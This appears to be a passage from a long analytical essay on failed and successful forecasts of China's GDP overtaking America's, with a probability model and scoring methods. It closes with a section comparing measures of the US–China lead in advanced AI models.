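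Estimates also differ on when China's GDP overtook America's at purchasing power parity (PPP). In 2023 Cebr dated it to 2013, whereas the IMF first announced 2014 and its current data show 2016.

Forecasters have rarely confused nominal GDP with GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP). The exception is Standard Chartered's later report, which combined nominal GDP with PPP exchange rates. Most of the confusion was among journalists and readers, and it explains none of the nine missed dates.

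### The Soviet Union and Japan

China is the third country since the Second World War that prominent forecasters have expected to overtake America, after the Soviet Union and Japan, neither of which did.

| Forecast | Published | Overtaking date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Samuelson on the Soviet Union | 1961 | 1984–97 | Did not happen |
| Paul Samuelson on the Soviet Union | 1967 | 1977–95 | Did not happen |
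| Paul Samuelson on the Soviet Union | 1980 | 2002–12 | Did not happen |
| Herman Kahn on Japan | 1970 | About 2000 | Japan at just under half of US GDP in 2000 |

Samuelson, a Nobel-winning American economist, wrote the best-selling economics textbook of the period. Its 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half of America's and growing faster, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). The 1967 edition, cited by 4liberty.eu, moved the earliest date for the Soviet Union to overtake America seven years closer, contrary to the post's claim that later editions always pushed the date back. Later revisions did push it back, by 25 years. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its economy was barely half the size of America's, according to The Week.

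Samuelson forecast when the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and unlike most people who forecast China's rise, he gave ranges, each 10 to 18 years wide. The forecasts still failed because the Soviet growth rates behind them were wrong.

Part of the problem was unreliable data. Official figures showed the Soviet economy growing 84-fold between 1928 and 1985, but the Soviet economist Girsh Khanin estimated that it had grown less than sevenfold, The Week reported. Textbook writers did not allow for this. *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that between 1960 and 1980 textbooks described the Soviet economy as growing faster than America's, yet kept the ratio of the two economies' sizes constant. Both claims cannot be true over twenty years, but the textbooks played down the uncertainty.

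Levy and Peart blamed a simple model that assumed every country used its resources efficiently. More left-wing textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner described Soviet institutions in more detail and avoided the mistake, which suggests that ideology was not the main cause. Bryan Caplan disagreed in the Bet On It post *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, arguing that ideology would appear to matter more in a sample that included openly right-wing economists.

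Kahn, a futurist and nuclear strategist, overestimated Japan's growth. According to Aliber's *Japan — The First Superstate?* (2002), he expected output to grow by about 9% a year until 2000 and reach nearly 16 times its 1970 level. Growth of 9% a year gives a 13-fold rise over 30 years, so the 16-fold figure required slightly faster growth. Wilson and Purushothaman put Japan's actual growth at 5.0% a year in the 1970s, 4.0% in the 1980s and 1.8% in the 1990s. At those rates, output less than triples over the 30 years.

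Japan's GDP came close to America's for a while. The yen more than quadrupled against the dollar between 1970 and 1995, and in 1995 a Los Angeles Times article predicted that Japan's GDP would match America's within months, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Five years later it was just under half of America's. The yen's rise had brought Japan closer than growth alone would have, and its later fall reversed much of that gain. In the Wall Street Journal report, Lawrence Summers saw a real possibility that forecasts of China's rise would look as mistaken.

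Two earlier forecasts, both wrong, are thin evidence for a base rate. The forecasts also went wrong for different reasons. Soviet growth was overstated in the data, Japanese growth slowed sharply, and China grew about as forecast but its prices and currency did not move as expected. People also misremember the precedents. Many think Ezra Vogel's bestseller *Japan as Number One*, from the late 1970s, forecast that Japan would have the largest economy, but Asia Sentinel's *Can Japan Return to No. 1?* points out that it did not.

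### Overtakings that did happen

Economies overtake each other fairly often, and forecasters have predicted some of these events well.

| Overtaking | Forecast date | Source of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China passes Germany | By 2007 | Goldman Sachs, 2003 | 2007 |
| China passes Japan | About 2015 | Goldman Sachs, 2003 | 2010 |
| China passes America at PPP | 2016 | IMF tables, 2011 | 2016 |
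| India passes Britain | 2018 | Cebr, 2014 | 2021 |
| India passes Japan | 2025 | Cebr, 2024 | Not yet |

China passed Japan five years earlier than forecast because its GDP in dollars grew by about 18% a year between 2000 and 2010, while Japan barely grew. China's real growth was faster than Goldman had projected, its prices rose and the yuan strengthened. These three factors made the forecast too cautious, and they later led to errors in forecasts of China overtaking America.

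Even short-range forecasts can be wrong, as those for India show. In December 2024 Cebr expected India's GDP to pass Japan's in 2025. It didn't, and a year later Cebr moved the date to 2026. The IMF's October 2026 data now put the crossover in 2027.

Statistical revisions can also change when, or whether, one economy overtook another. In December 2019 Cebr reported that India had "decisively" overtaken Britain that year, but three years later it said revised figures put the overtaking in 2021. Cebr also announced in 2011 that Brazil had passed Britain, then admitted in 2014 that the revised data no longer showed this. If it can take years to establish which economy was ahead in the past, a forecast of a narrow lead in 2036 or 2042 cannot be accurate to a single year.

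### Were these only scenarios?

Some forecasters say that their dates were never predictions. Goldman's defence is the strongest, because its economists described 2041 as an optimistic case in 2003 and again in 2005, long before anyone could know whether the date was right. The 2022 paper describes its results "less as a forecast" than as a way of uncovering broad trends, and Guillemette makes a similar point about the OECD's scenarios.

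Still, Goldman's economists treated their projections as forecasts when it suited them. The 2022 paper refers to a "forecast model", gives reasons for expecting China to overtake America, and compares the 2011 projections with the outcome in a chart of "forecast errors". It also has a chapter on what the projections mean for investors, who need to know how likely a scenario is before acting on it.

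A scenario claims that if certain things happen, a certain result will follow, so anyone can test it once its conditions have been met. Goldman's 2011 projection assumed that China and America would keep growing at certain rates, and in the 2010s both did. The 2026 date failed anyway because the dollar rose, so Goldman cannot blame that miss on China's development. That defence does work for the 2041 date, which is not yet due.

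The Economist has a weaker case for saying that its date was not a forecast. It let readers enter their own assumptions, but it also published a "best guess" and then bet on 2018. Cebr cannot make that case at all, since it regularly writes that it forecasts or expects China to overtake America in a given year.

Hofman's 2035 date is closer to a genuine scenario. In the Wall Street Journal report he said that China could overtake by then if it raised its retirement age, let more rural workers move to cities and took steps to raise productivity, such as spending more on education and health care. With only limited reforms, or after a debt crisis, it would not. Readers can check whether each condition is met, but he did not say how likely they were, so neither outcome in 2035 could prove him wrong.

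## Replacing a single date with probabilities

Like Hofman, most forecasters gave no probabilities. Ranges without probabilities are not much better than single dates. In 2021 Bloomberg forecast that China would overtake America sometime between 2031 and "never", according to The Diplomat's *Can China's Economy Overtake the United States?* (2021). Only an overtaking before 2031 could prove that wrong. In January 2023 the American bank Citi found that China would overtake in the 2030s under a range of plausible assumptions, and called the overtaking inevitable. Its range did not include the possibility that the ratio of China's GDP to America's would level off.

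A fairly simple model can produce a more useful forecast, which gives the probability that China's GDP will have overtaken America's by 2035, by 2045 and so on.

### Drift and volatility

The formula for a single overtaking date assumes that the ratio grows by the same percentage every year, but the actual rate varies. The ratio fell by 8.1% in 2022, 6.2% in 2023, 2.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025, and the IMF expects it to rise by 3.8% in 2026.

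The model splits the ratio's yearly change into an average gain, called the drift, and random movement around it. The volatility is the typical size of that movement, measured as a standard deviation. With a drift of 2% and a volatility of 5%, the ratio changes by between −3% and +7% in about two years out of three.

Drift adds up in full over time, while random movements partly cancel out. Over 9 years, a drift of 2% a year adds 18%, and random movements of 5% a year typically amount to 5% × √9, or 15%. Over 19 years, the figures are 38% and 22%.

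The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, so that equal percentage changes become equal steps. This starts at ln(0.66) in 2026, and China overtakes when the logarithm reaches zero, a rise of 0.416.

The table estimates drift and volatility from the yearly changes in the logarithm of the ratio, using the IMF's October 2026 figures.

| Period | Average yearly change | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
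| 2001–10 | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| 2011–20 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 2021–26 | −1.0% | 6.4% |
| 2001–26 | 6.6% | 7.7% |

Volatility is highest for the whole period because it also includes the fall in the drift from 12% to −1%. It was about 6% within each shorter period and has been 5.2% since 2013. The calculations below use 5%, which is at the low end.

Past data are much less informative about the drift. The drift has not been constant since 2000, and even if it had been, 26 yearly changes with a volatility of 5% would only be enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points either way.

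### The chance of overtaking by a given year

Call the distance a, the drift m, the volatility s and the number of years t. The probability that the ratio reaches 100% at some point within t years is

**N((mt − a) ÷ (s√t)) + exp(2ma ÷ s²) × N((−a − mt) ÷ (s√t))**

N(x) is the chance that a normally distributed (bell-curve) variable with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below x. For example, N(0) is 50% and N(−1) is about 16%.

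The part before the plus sign is the chance that China is ahead at the end of the t years, and the part after it is the chance that China overtook earlier but is behind again by then.

For 2045, t is 19. With a drift of 2% and a volatility of 5%, mt is 0.38 and s√t is 0.218.

- Chance of being ahead in 2045: N((0.38 − 0.416) ÷ 0.218) = N(−0.163) ≈ 43.5%
- Chance of having been ahead and fallen back: exp(6.65) × N(−3.65) ≈ 771 × 0.000131 ≈ 10.1%

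The total is about 54%. The next table gives the same calculation for other drifts and years.

| Drift | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 23% | 34% |
| 2% | 9% | 31% | 54% | 70% |
| 3% | 22% | 59% | 83% | 93% |
| 4% | 43% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

Raising the drift from 0% to 4% increases the chance of overtaking by 2045 from 6% to 96%. Volatility matters less for that date. With a drift of 2%, raising volatility from 5% to 8% increases the chance of overtaking by 2045 only from 54% to 61%, although it increases the chance by 2035 from 9% to 25%.

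### Mixing several drifts

Nobody knows the drift, so a forecaster should give each possible drift a weight and average the results rather than pick one row of the table. The weights below are judgements, explained in the right-hand column.

| Drift | Weight | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 15% | China's growth falls below America's, or the yuan keeps losing value in real terms |
| 0% | 20% | The ratio stays near today's 66% |
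| 1% | 25% | China's growth advantage shrinks after 2031 |
| 2% | 20% | Slightly faster than the IMF's projection of 1.6% continues for decades |
| 3% | 15% | The yuan also recovers part of its fall |
| 4% | 5% | The yuan recovers most of its fall and China keeps a large growth advantage |

The average drift is 1.15%, somewhat below the IMF's rate because China's growth slows in most long-run models. The mixture's probability for 2045 is the sum of each weight multiplied by the 2045 figure for that drift, which comes to 35%. The last row shows the result of using the average drift alone.

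| | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 8% | 23% | 35% | 43% | 69% |
| Single drift of 1.15% | 3% | 13% | 27% | 39% | 92% |

The mixture gives a higher chance that China overtakes early and a much higher chance that it doesn't overtake this century, 31% against 8%. Using a single positive drift in effect assumes that China will overtake eventually, because in this model the probability of overtaking approaches 100% over time whenever the drift is zero or more.

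Uncertainty about the drift grows in proportion to time, while uncertainty from the random yearly movements grows only with the square root of time. The drifts in the mixture have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the yearly movements are the larger source of uncertainty until the late 2030s, about 12 years out, and the drift is the larger source after that.

The years since 2021 show how badly a forecast can do when it assumes a single drift. Cebr's December 2021 forecast that China would overtake America in 2030 implied that the ratio would rise by about 3% a year from 77%. With that drift and a volatility of 5%, the chance that the ratio would be as low as 66% in 2026 was about 0.4%. A volatility of 8% raises the chance only to about 5%. With a drift of zero and a volatility of 5%, the chance was about 9%, so giving that drift some weight would have made the outcome much less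 surprising.

### What the model leaves out

The model keeps each drift constant, but a country's growth advantage normally shrinks as it catches up. Suppose the drift is 2% now and halves every ten years. It can then add at most 0.02 × 10 ÷ ln(2), or 0.29, which is less than the 0.416 China needs. Without favorable shocks, China's GDP would level off at about 88% of America's. The drift can also change sign, as in Cebr's (2023) forecast that America would retake the lead in 2057. For both reasons, the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 are probably too high.

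The model also treats every shock as permanent. If a weak currency tends to recover, the ratio should grow faster after a large fall in the yuan, and the uncertainty decades ahead should be smaller than s√t. Since 2013 the correlation between one year's change in the ratio and the next year's has been about +0.2. This is weak evidence that falls tend to be followed by more falls rather than recoveries, but 13 pairs of years are too few to settle it.

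Revisions to GDP change the starting ratio. A comment on Manifold's *In which decade will China's GDP surpass US GDP?*, a market where users bet play money, used 2023 figures of $17.79 trillion for China and $27.36 trillion for America, a ratio of 65%. The IMF now puts that year's figures at $18.37 trillion and $27.83 trillion, or 66%. If the ratio drifts upward by 2% a year, a revision of that size would bring the projected crossing forward by about nine months.

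The formula counts an overtaking at any moment, but forecasters compare annual GDP. A standard correction for this adds 0.58 × s to the distance a. With a drift of 2%, it lowers the probability of an overtaking by 2035 from 9% to about 6%, and by 2045 from 54% to about 48%.

Most of these corrections would lower the probability, so if you accept the weights, 35% by 2045 is more likely too high than too low.

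### Scoring a probability

Nobody can call a forecast of 35% right or wrong after one event, but it can still be scored. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

**Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

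Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 35% and says so expects a score of 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35², or about 0.23. Saying 0% would raise the expected score to 0.35, and saying 100% would raise it to 0.65.

A single date can be compared with the mixture by treating it as a probability of 0% before that year and 100% from then on. The table scores three forecasts on whether China has overtaken America by 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, and averages each forecast's four scores.

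| What happens | "2035" | "2045" | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| China overtakes in 2038 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| China overtakes in 2045 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| China has not overtaken by 2050 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

A single date scores better than the mixture when it is right or nearly right, and much worse when the overtaking doesn't happen. The four scores in each cell all depend on one event, so they cannot show which forecaster is better; that would take many forecasts of different events.

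The forecast can also be tested before 2050, because the model predicts the ratio for every year until then. The mixture gives roughly a 90% chance that the ratio will be between 61% and 73% in 2027, and between 56% and 87% in 2031. The IMF projects 67% and 71% for those years.

Statisticians score such ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which describes a software package for these scores, applies the score to forecasts of American GDP growth in each quarter of 2014. The forecasts use data up to the end of 2013, and their spread widens from the first quarter to the fourth.

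### What prediction sites say

Some websites already collect probabilities for this question. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users, and Manifold uses the price of a bet as the probability. The table compares their figures with the mixture.

| Site | China overtakes | Date of figure | Probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Before 2030 | November 2025 | 9% | under 1% |
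| Manifold | Before 2030 | May 2026 | 19% | under 1% |
| Manifold | Before 2040 | April 2025 | 36% | 20% |
| Manifold | By the end of the 2030s | September 2025 | 34% | 20% |
| Manifold | Before 2040 | May 2026 | 55% | 20% |
| Metaculus | Before 2041 | February 2025 | 59% | 23% |
| Metaculus | Before 2041 | November 2025 | 58% | 23% |
| Metaculus | Before 2041 | June 2026 | 63% | 23% |

The longest-running of these questions, Metaculus' *Will China's GDP exceed the United States' GDP in any year* (2018), covers the years before 2041. It can only sensibly refer to market exchange rates, because China passed America at PPP in 2016. In February 2025, the middle half of its 399 forecasters gave probabilities between 42% and 75%. By June 2026 it had 435 forecasters, and their combined probability was 63%.

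The model gives 63% only if the drift is about 3.1%, twice the pace the IMF projects. The forecasters must therefore expect the yuan to recover, or China to outgrow America by a wider margin than the IMF projects. Their answers to Metaculus' *What will be the China-to-USA GDP ratio in 2050?* (2020) suggest a lower drift. In November 2025 the median was 118%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about 87% to 162%. To reach those three figures from 66% in 2026, the ratio would have to grow by 2.4%, 1.1% and 3.7% a year, respectively. Unlike most banks, the Metaculus forecasters gave a large probability, roughly a third, to China still being behind in 2050.

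In a conditional version of the Metaculus question, eight forecasters put the chance of China overtaking before 2041 at 70% if China mass-produces chips by 2033 with extreme ultraviolet light, the technique used to make the most advanced ones, and at 50% if it does not. The group is very small, and the gap does not show that chips would cause the overtaking, since China would probably be doing well in other ways if it managed this.

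The figures for 2030 are much harder to defend. For China to overtake by 2029, the ratio would have to rise by about 15% a year for three years. Even with a drift of 4% and a volatility of 8%, the model's probability of this is below 3%. The 9% comes from 131 forecasters who answered *Will China's GDP Overtake the US Before 2030?* (notfadeaway, 2022). The latest ratio was 77% when that question opened, and some forecasters may not have updated their answers since.

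Manifold's 19% has a more mundane explanation. One user wrote that betting against an early overtaking was not worth it, because it would lock up play money until 2030 for a 15% return. A price can stay wrong for years if nobody bothers to correct it.

The same problem may explain why Manifold's markets disagree with one another. *Will China's nominal GDP exceed the U.S.'s before 2040?* stood at 36% in April 2025, and *Will China really surpass US GDP by the 2030s?* stood at 34% that September. Eight months later, the market on which decade China would overtake the U.S. implied a 55% chance before 2040, with 19% for the years before 2030 and 36% for the 2030s. It had the 2040s at 13% and a later date or never at 32%. Nothing in the GDP data for those months would justify a rise of about 20 points.

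The 2030 questions will be the first that can be scored. If China has not overtaken America by then, the 9% forecast on Metaculus will get a Brier score of 0.008 and the 19% forecast on Manifold will get 0.036. Both scores are good even though the forecasts were probably far too high, because the Brier score penalises small errors near zero very lightly.

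## Forecasts of who will lead in advanced AI

GDP forecasts can be checked against figures the IMF publishes twice a year, but nobody publishes an agreed figure for leadership in AI. An AI lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another on a stated measure, in months or as a score, but many forecasters never state the measure.

### Forecasts about countries, 2017 to 2024

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, to lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans soon repeated these goals as a forecast. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that on its own timetable China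 would catch up by 2020, be better than America by 2025 and dominate by 2030. The plan's goal for 2025 was more modest, because it was to lead in only some technologies and applications.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, was more specific in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He argued that researchers had already made the big discoveries and that success now depended on putting them to use, which favoured China because of its entrepreneurs and abundant data. He divided AI into four kinds and estimated how capability was split between China and the United States.

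| Kind of AI | China–US split, 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (such as recommendations) | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business (such as credit scoring) | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception (such as face and speech recognition) | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous (such as driverless cars) | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee gave a date for his forecast but no way to measure it, so nobody can say whether internet AI stood at 60–40 in 2023. His premise is easier to judge, because the most important development of those five years was a new kind of product, the chatbot built on a large language model, and American companies led it. Lee later measured the gap in months, telling Reuters in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas.

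In March 2019 Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, made the early forecast that is easiest to check. They extended the trends in each country's share of highly cited AI papers and projected that China would pass America in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. This appears to have been roughly right. China leads in publications and has 41% of the top papers, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the latest edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The comparison is only approximate, because Stanford's list of top papers may not match the Allen Institute's top 1%.

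In August 2020 Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison warned that China had become a full competitor in AI and could overtake America within the decade. A US government commission that Schmidt chaired repeated the warning in March 2021, adding the condition that current trends did not change. This condition makes the forecast hard to score, because if America is still ahead in 2031, the commission can say that its warning changed those trends.

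In May 2024 Schmidt thought America was two or three years ahead, and in December 2024 he said that China had caught up in the previous six months. Measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, support neither estimate. In its data, which run from 2023 to December 2025, the American lead peaked at 14 months in May 2024, about half of Schmidt's estimate that month, and was never shorter than four months.

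### Measures that disagree

The Allen Institute's forecast about papers was roughly right, but the best models still came from America. Which country leads depends on the measure, much as the ratio of China's GDP to America's depends on whether economists use PPP or market exchange rates.

| Measure | Figures | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 50 American, 30 Chinese | US |
| Private investment | $285.9 billion in America | US |
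| Research papers | 41% of top papers are Chinese | China |
| Models that others have built on | Over 100,000 based on Alibaba's Qwen | China |
| Computing power used in training | GPT-5 about 16 times Kimi K2 Thinking | US |

The figures for models, investment and papers come from Stanford's index, by way of Caixin Global. The figure for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Counting adaptations therefore favours China, while counting revenue would favour companies that charge for access. Z.ai, one of China's strongest AI developers, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026),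 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investors were making a forecast of their own when they valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times that revenue.

Computing power is an input, so a country can lead in it without having the best models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, which scored 150 on Epoch's index. It estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶, more than seven times as much as GPT-5, and scored 147. Epoch calls the two American estimates speculative, but even if they are far off, Grok 4 used more computing power than GPT-5 and scored lower.

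All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a Chinese model's lag behind o3 is four months longer if measured from the announcement. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither governments nor companies have much reason to disclose their progress, so outsiders rarely see the true state of the competition until an event such as DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

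### How many months behind

Most estimates of the gap between the two countries compare their best publicly available models and are given in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months. At the end of 2025 it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

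A lag in months is less precise than it sounds, because models come out at intervals and the figure depends on how the gaps between releases are handled. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to do this. For example, an American company might release a model scoring 140 on 1 January and one scoring 150 on 1 July, and a Chinese company might release a model scoring 145 on 1 August.

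- Counting from the next American model above it, the Chinese model is one month behind.
- Counting from the next American model below it, the lag is seven months.
- On a straight line between the two American models, the frontier reached 145 on 1 April, so the lag is four months.

The blogger prefers smooth trend lines, because the other two methods either underestimate or overestimate the lag. In this example, Epoch's method gives a lag of one month. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release, so headlines from the week of a release report it at its smallest.

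According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, with an average score difference of eight points. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take almost seven months. Either the frontier sped up in 2026 or Epoch's method understates the lag, and probably both are true.

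CAISI measures the lag differently. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model is treated like a student with a capability θ, and each task like an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

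**p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ))**

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and a higher chance on easier tasks. CAISI finds the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then puts θ on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

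DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
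| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |

The gap is a few points on public tests and more than 30 points on the two tests that developers could not easily have trained on. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and tests on which every model scores above 90% can't separate good models from better ones. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes it harder to dismiss the choice as selective.

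CAISI has a stake in the answer. It is part of the US Commerce Department and describes itself as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder, a German news site, suspected a political agenda and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap. The index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, showed a roughly constant gap.

Two months later, CAISI estimated a shorter lag of six months. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

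### Percentages and rankings

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The index also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, although Epoch AI ranks an American model first throughout that period.

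Stanford used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Dividing one by the other gives the 2.7%, but that percentage has no useful meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same gap would be 8.4%. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a real but modest lead, and it covers only what Arena's users notice in an answer.

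Other percentages are just as hard to interpret. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10–15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, again the lowest on record. The figures all show the gap narrowing, but a reader can't convert them into months or a likely date for China to take the lead.

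In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, sooner than analysts had expected. According to Fortune (2026), they had thought a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable would not arrive until early 2027. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. The article's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks.

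Other tests of the same model did not support that. The Decoder reported that K3 came first in Arena's ranking for building websites and app interfaces, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Fable 5. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, however, it solved about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models in cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If so, K3 was a normal step in China's progress, and it surprised people because their expectations were too low.

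K3's ranking did not last either. By mid-September, two months later, it had fallen to ninth as newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI overtook it, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### The estimates from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the estimates by date. The longest American lead came after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when no Chinese model matched it for more than a year.

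| Date | Source | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | Combined benchmarks | 14 months |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Judgement | 2–3 years |
| December 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Judgement | None |
| February 2025 | Stanford | Arena ratings | None, briefly |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | Judgement | About 3 months in some core technologies |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Combined benchmarks | About 8 months |
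| March 2026 | Stanford | Arena ratings | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | Combined benchmarks | About 6 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Benchmark scores | 6% |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Ranking | Best Chinese model third |
| September 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Ranking | The same model ninth |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance scores | About 3% |

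America's lead over China in AI, measured in months, fell sharply in 2024 and has mostly been between four and eight months since. People's judgements of the lead changed much more than the measurements did. Within seven months, Schmidt went from saying the lead was two or three years to saying there was none, which resembles the way GDP forecasters assumed that recent trends would continue.

A steady lag also doesn't show what is keeping it steady. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into those it develops itself and those it derives from America. The second group includes smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They argue that today's lag does not show what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down to work on safety. The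 same argument applies to forecasts that China will overtake America. A developer that learns partly from the leader's models can stay close behind for years, but that help runs out as it catches up. Extending a shrinking gap past zero therefore assumes that China's own progress would be fast enough to replace that help.

### Musk's forecasts for Grok 5

Elon Musk has made the most specific recent forecasts about a company, his own xAI. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 5, xAI's next large model, would be the smartest AI in the world by a clear margin on every measure, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026 but had still not done so by early December.

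Musk's claims for other Grok models were more modest. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he put Grok 4.7 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 and thought Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable. He added that Grok 5 might surpass every model then available. On 10 November he admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reported the exchange.

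Musk's forecast runs for three months from 10 November, to 10 February 2027, so it is still open. It is narrower than the one he made a year earlier, which covered every model on every measure, whereas this one names a single rival model. Even if it comes true, Grok 5 would not necessarily lead, because Anthropic's Fable models are stronger than its Opus models. Musk also named no test, and a model can come first on one benchmark and far behind on another, as Kimi K3 did. Anthropic may release a successor to Opus 5.5 before February, but that would not affect the forecast, which is only about Opus 5.5.

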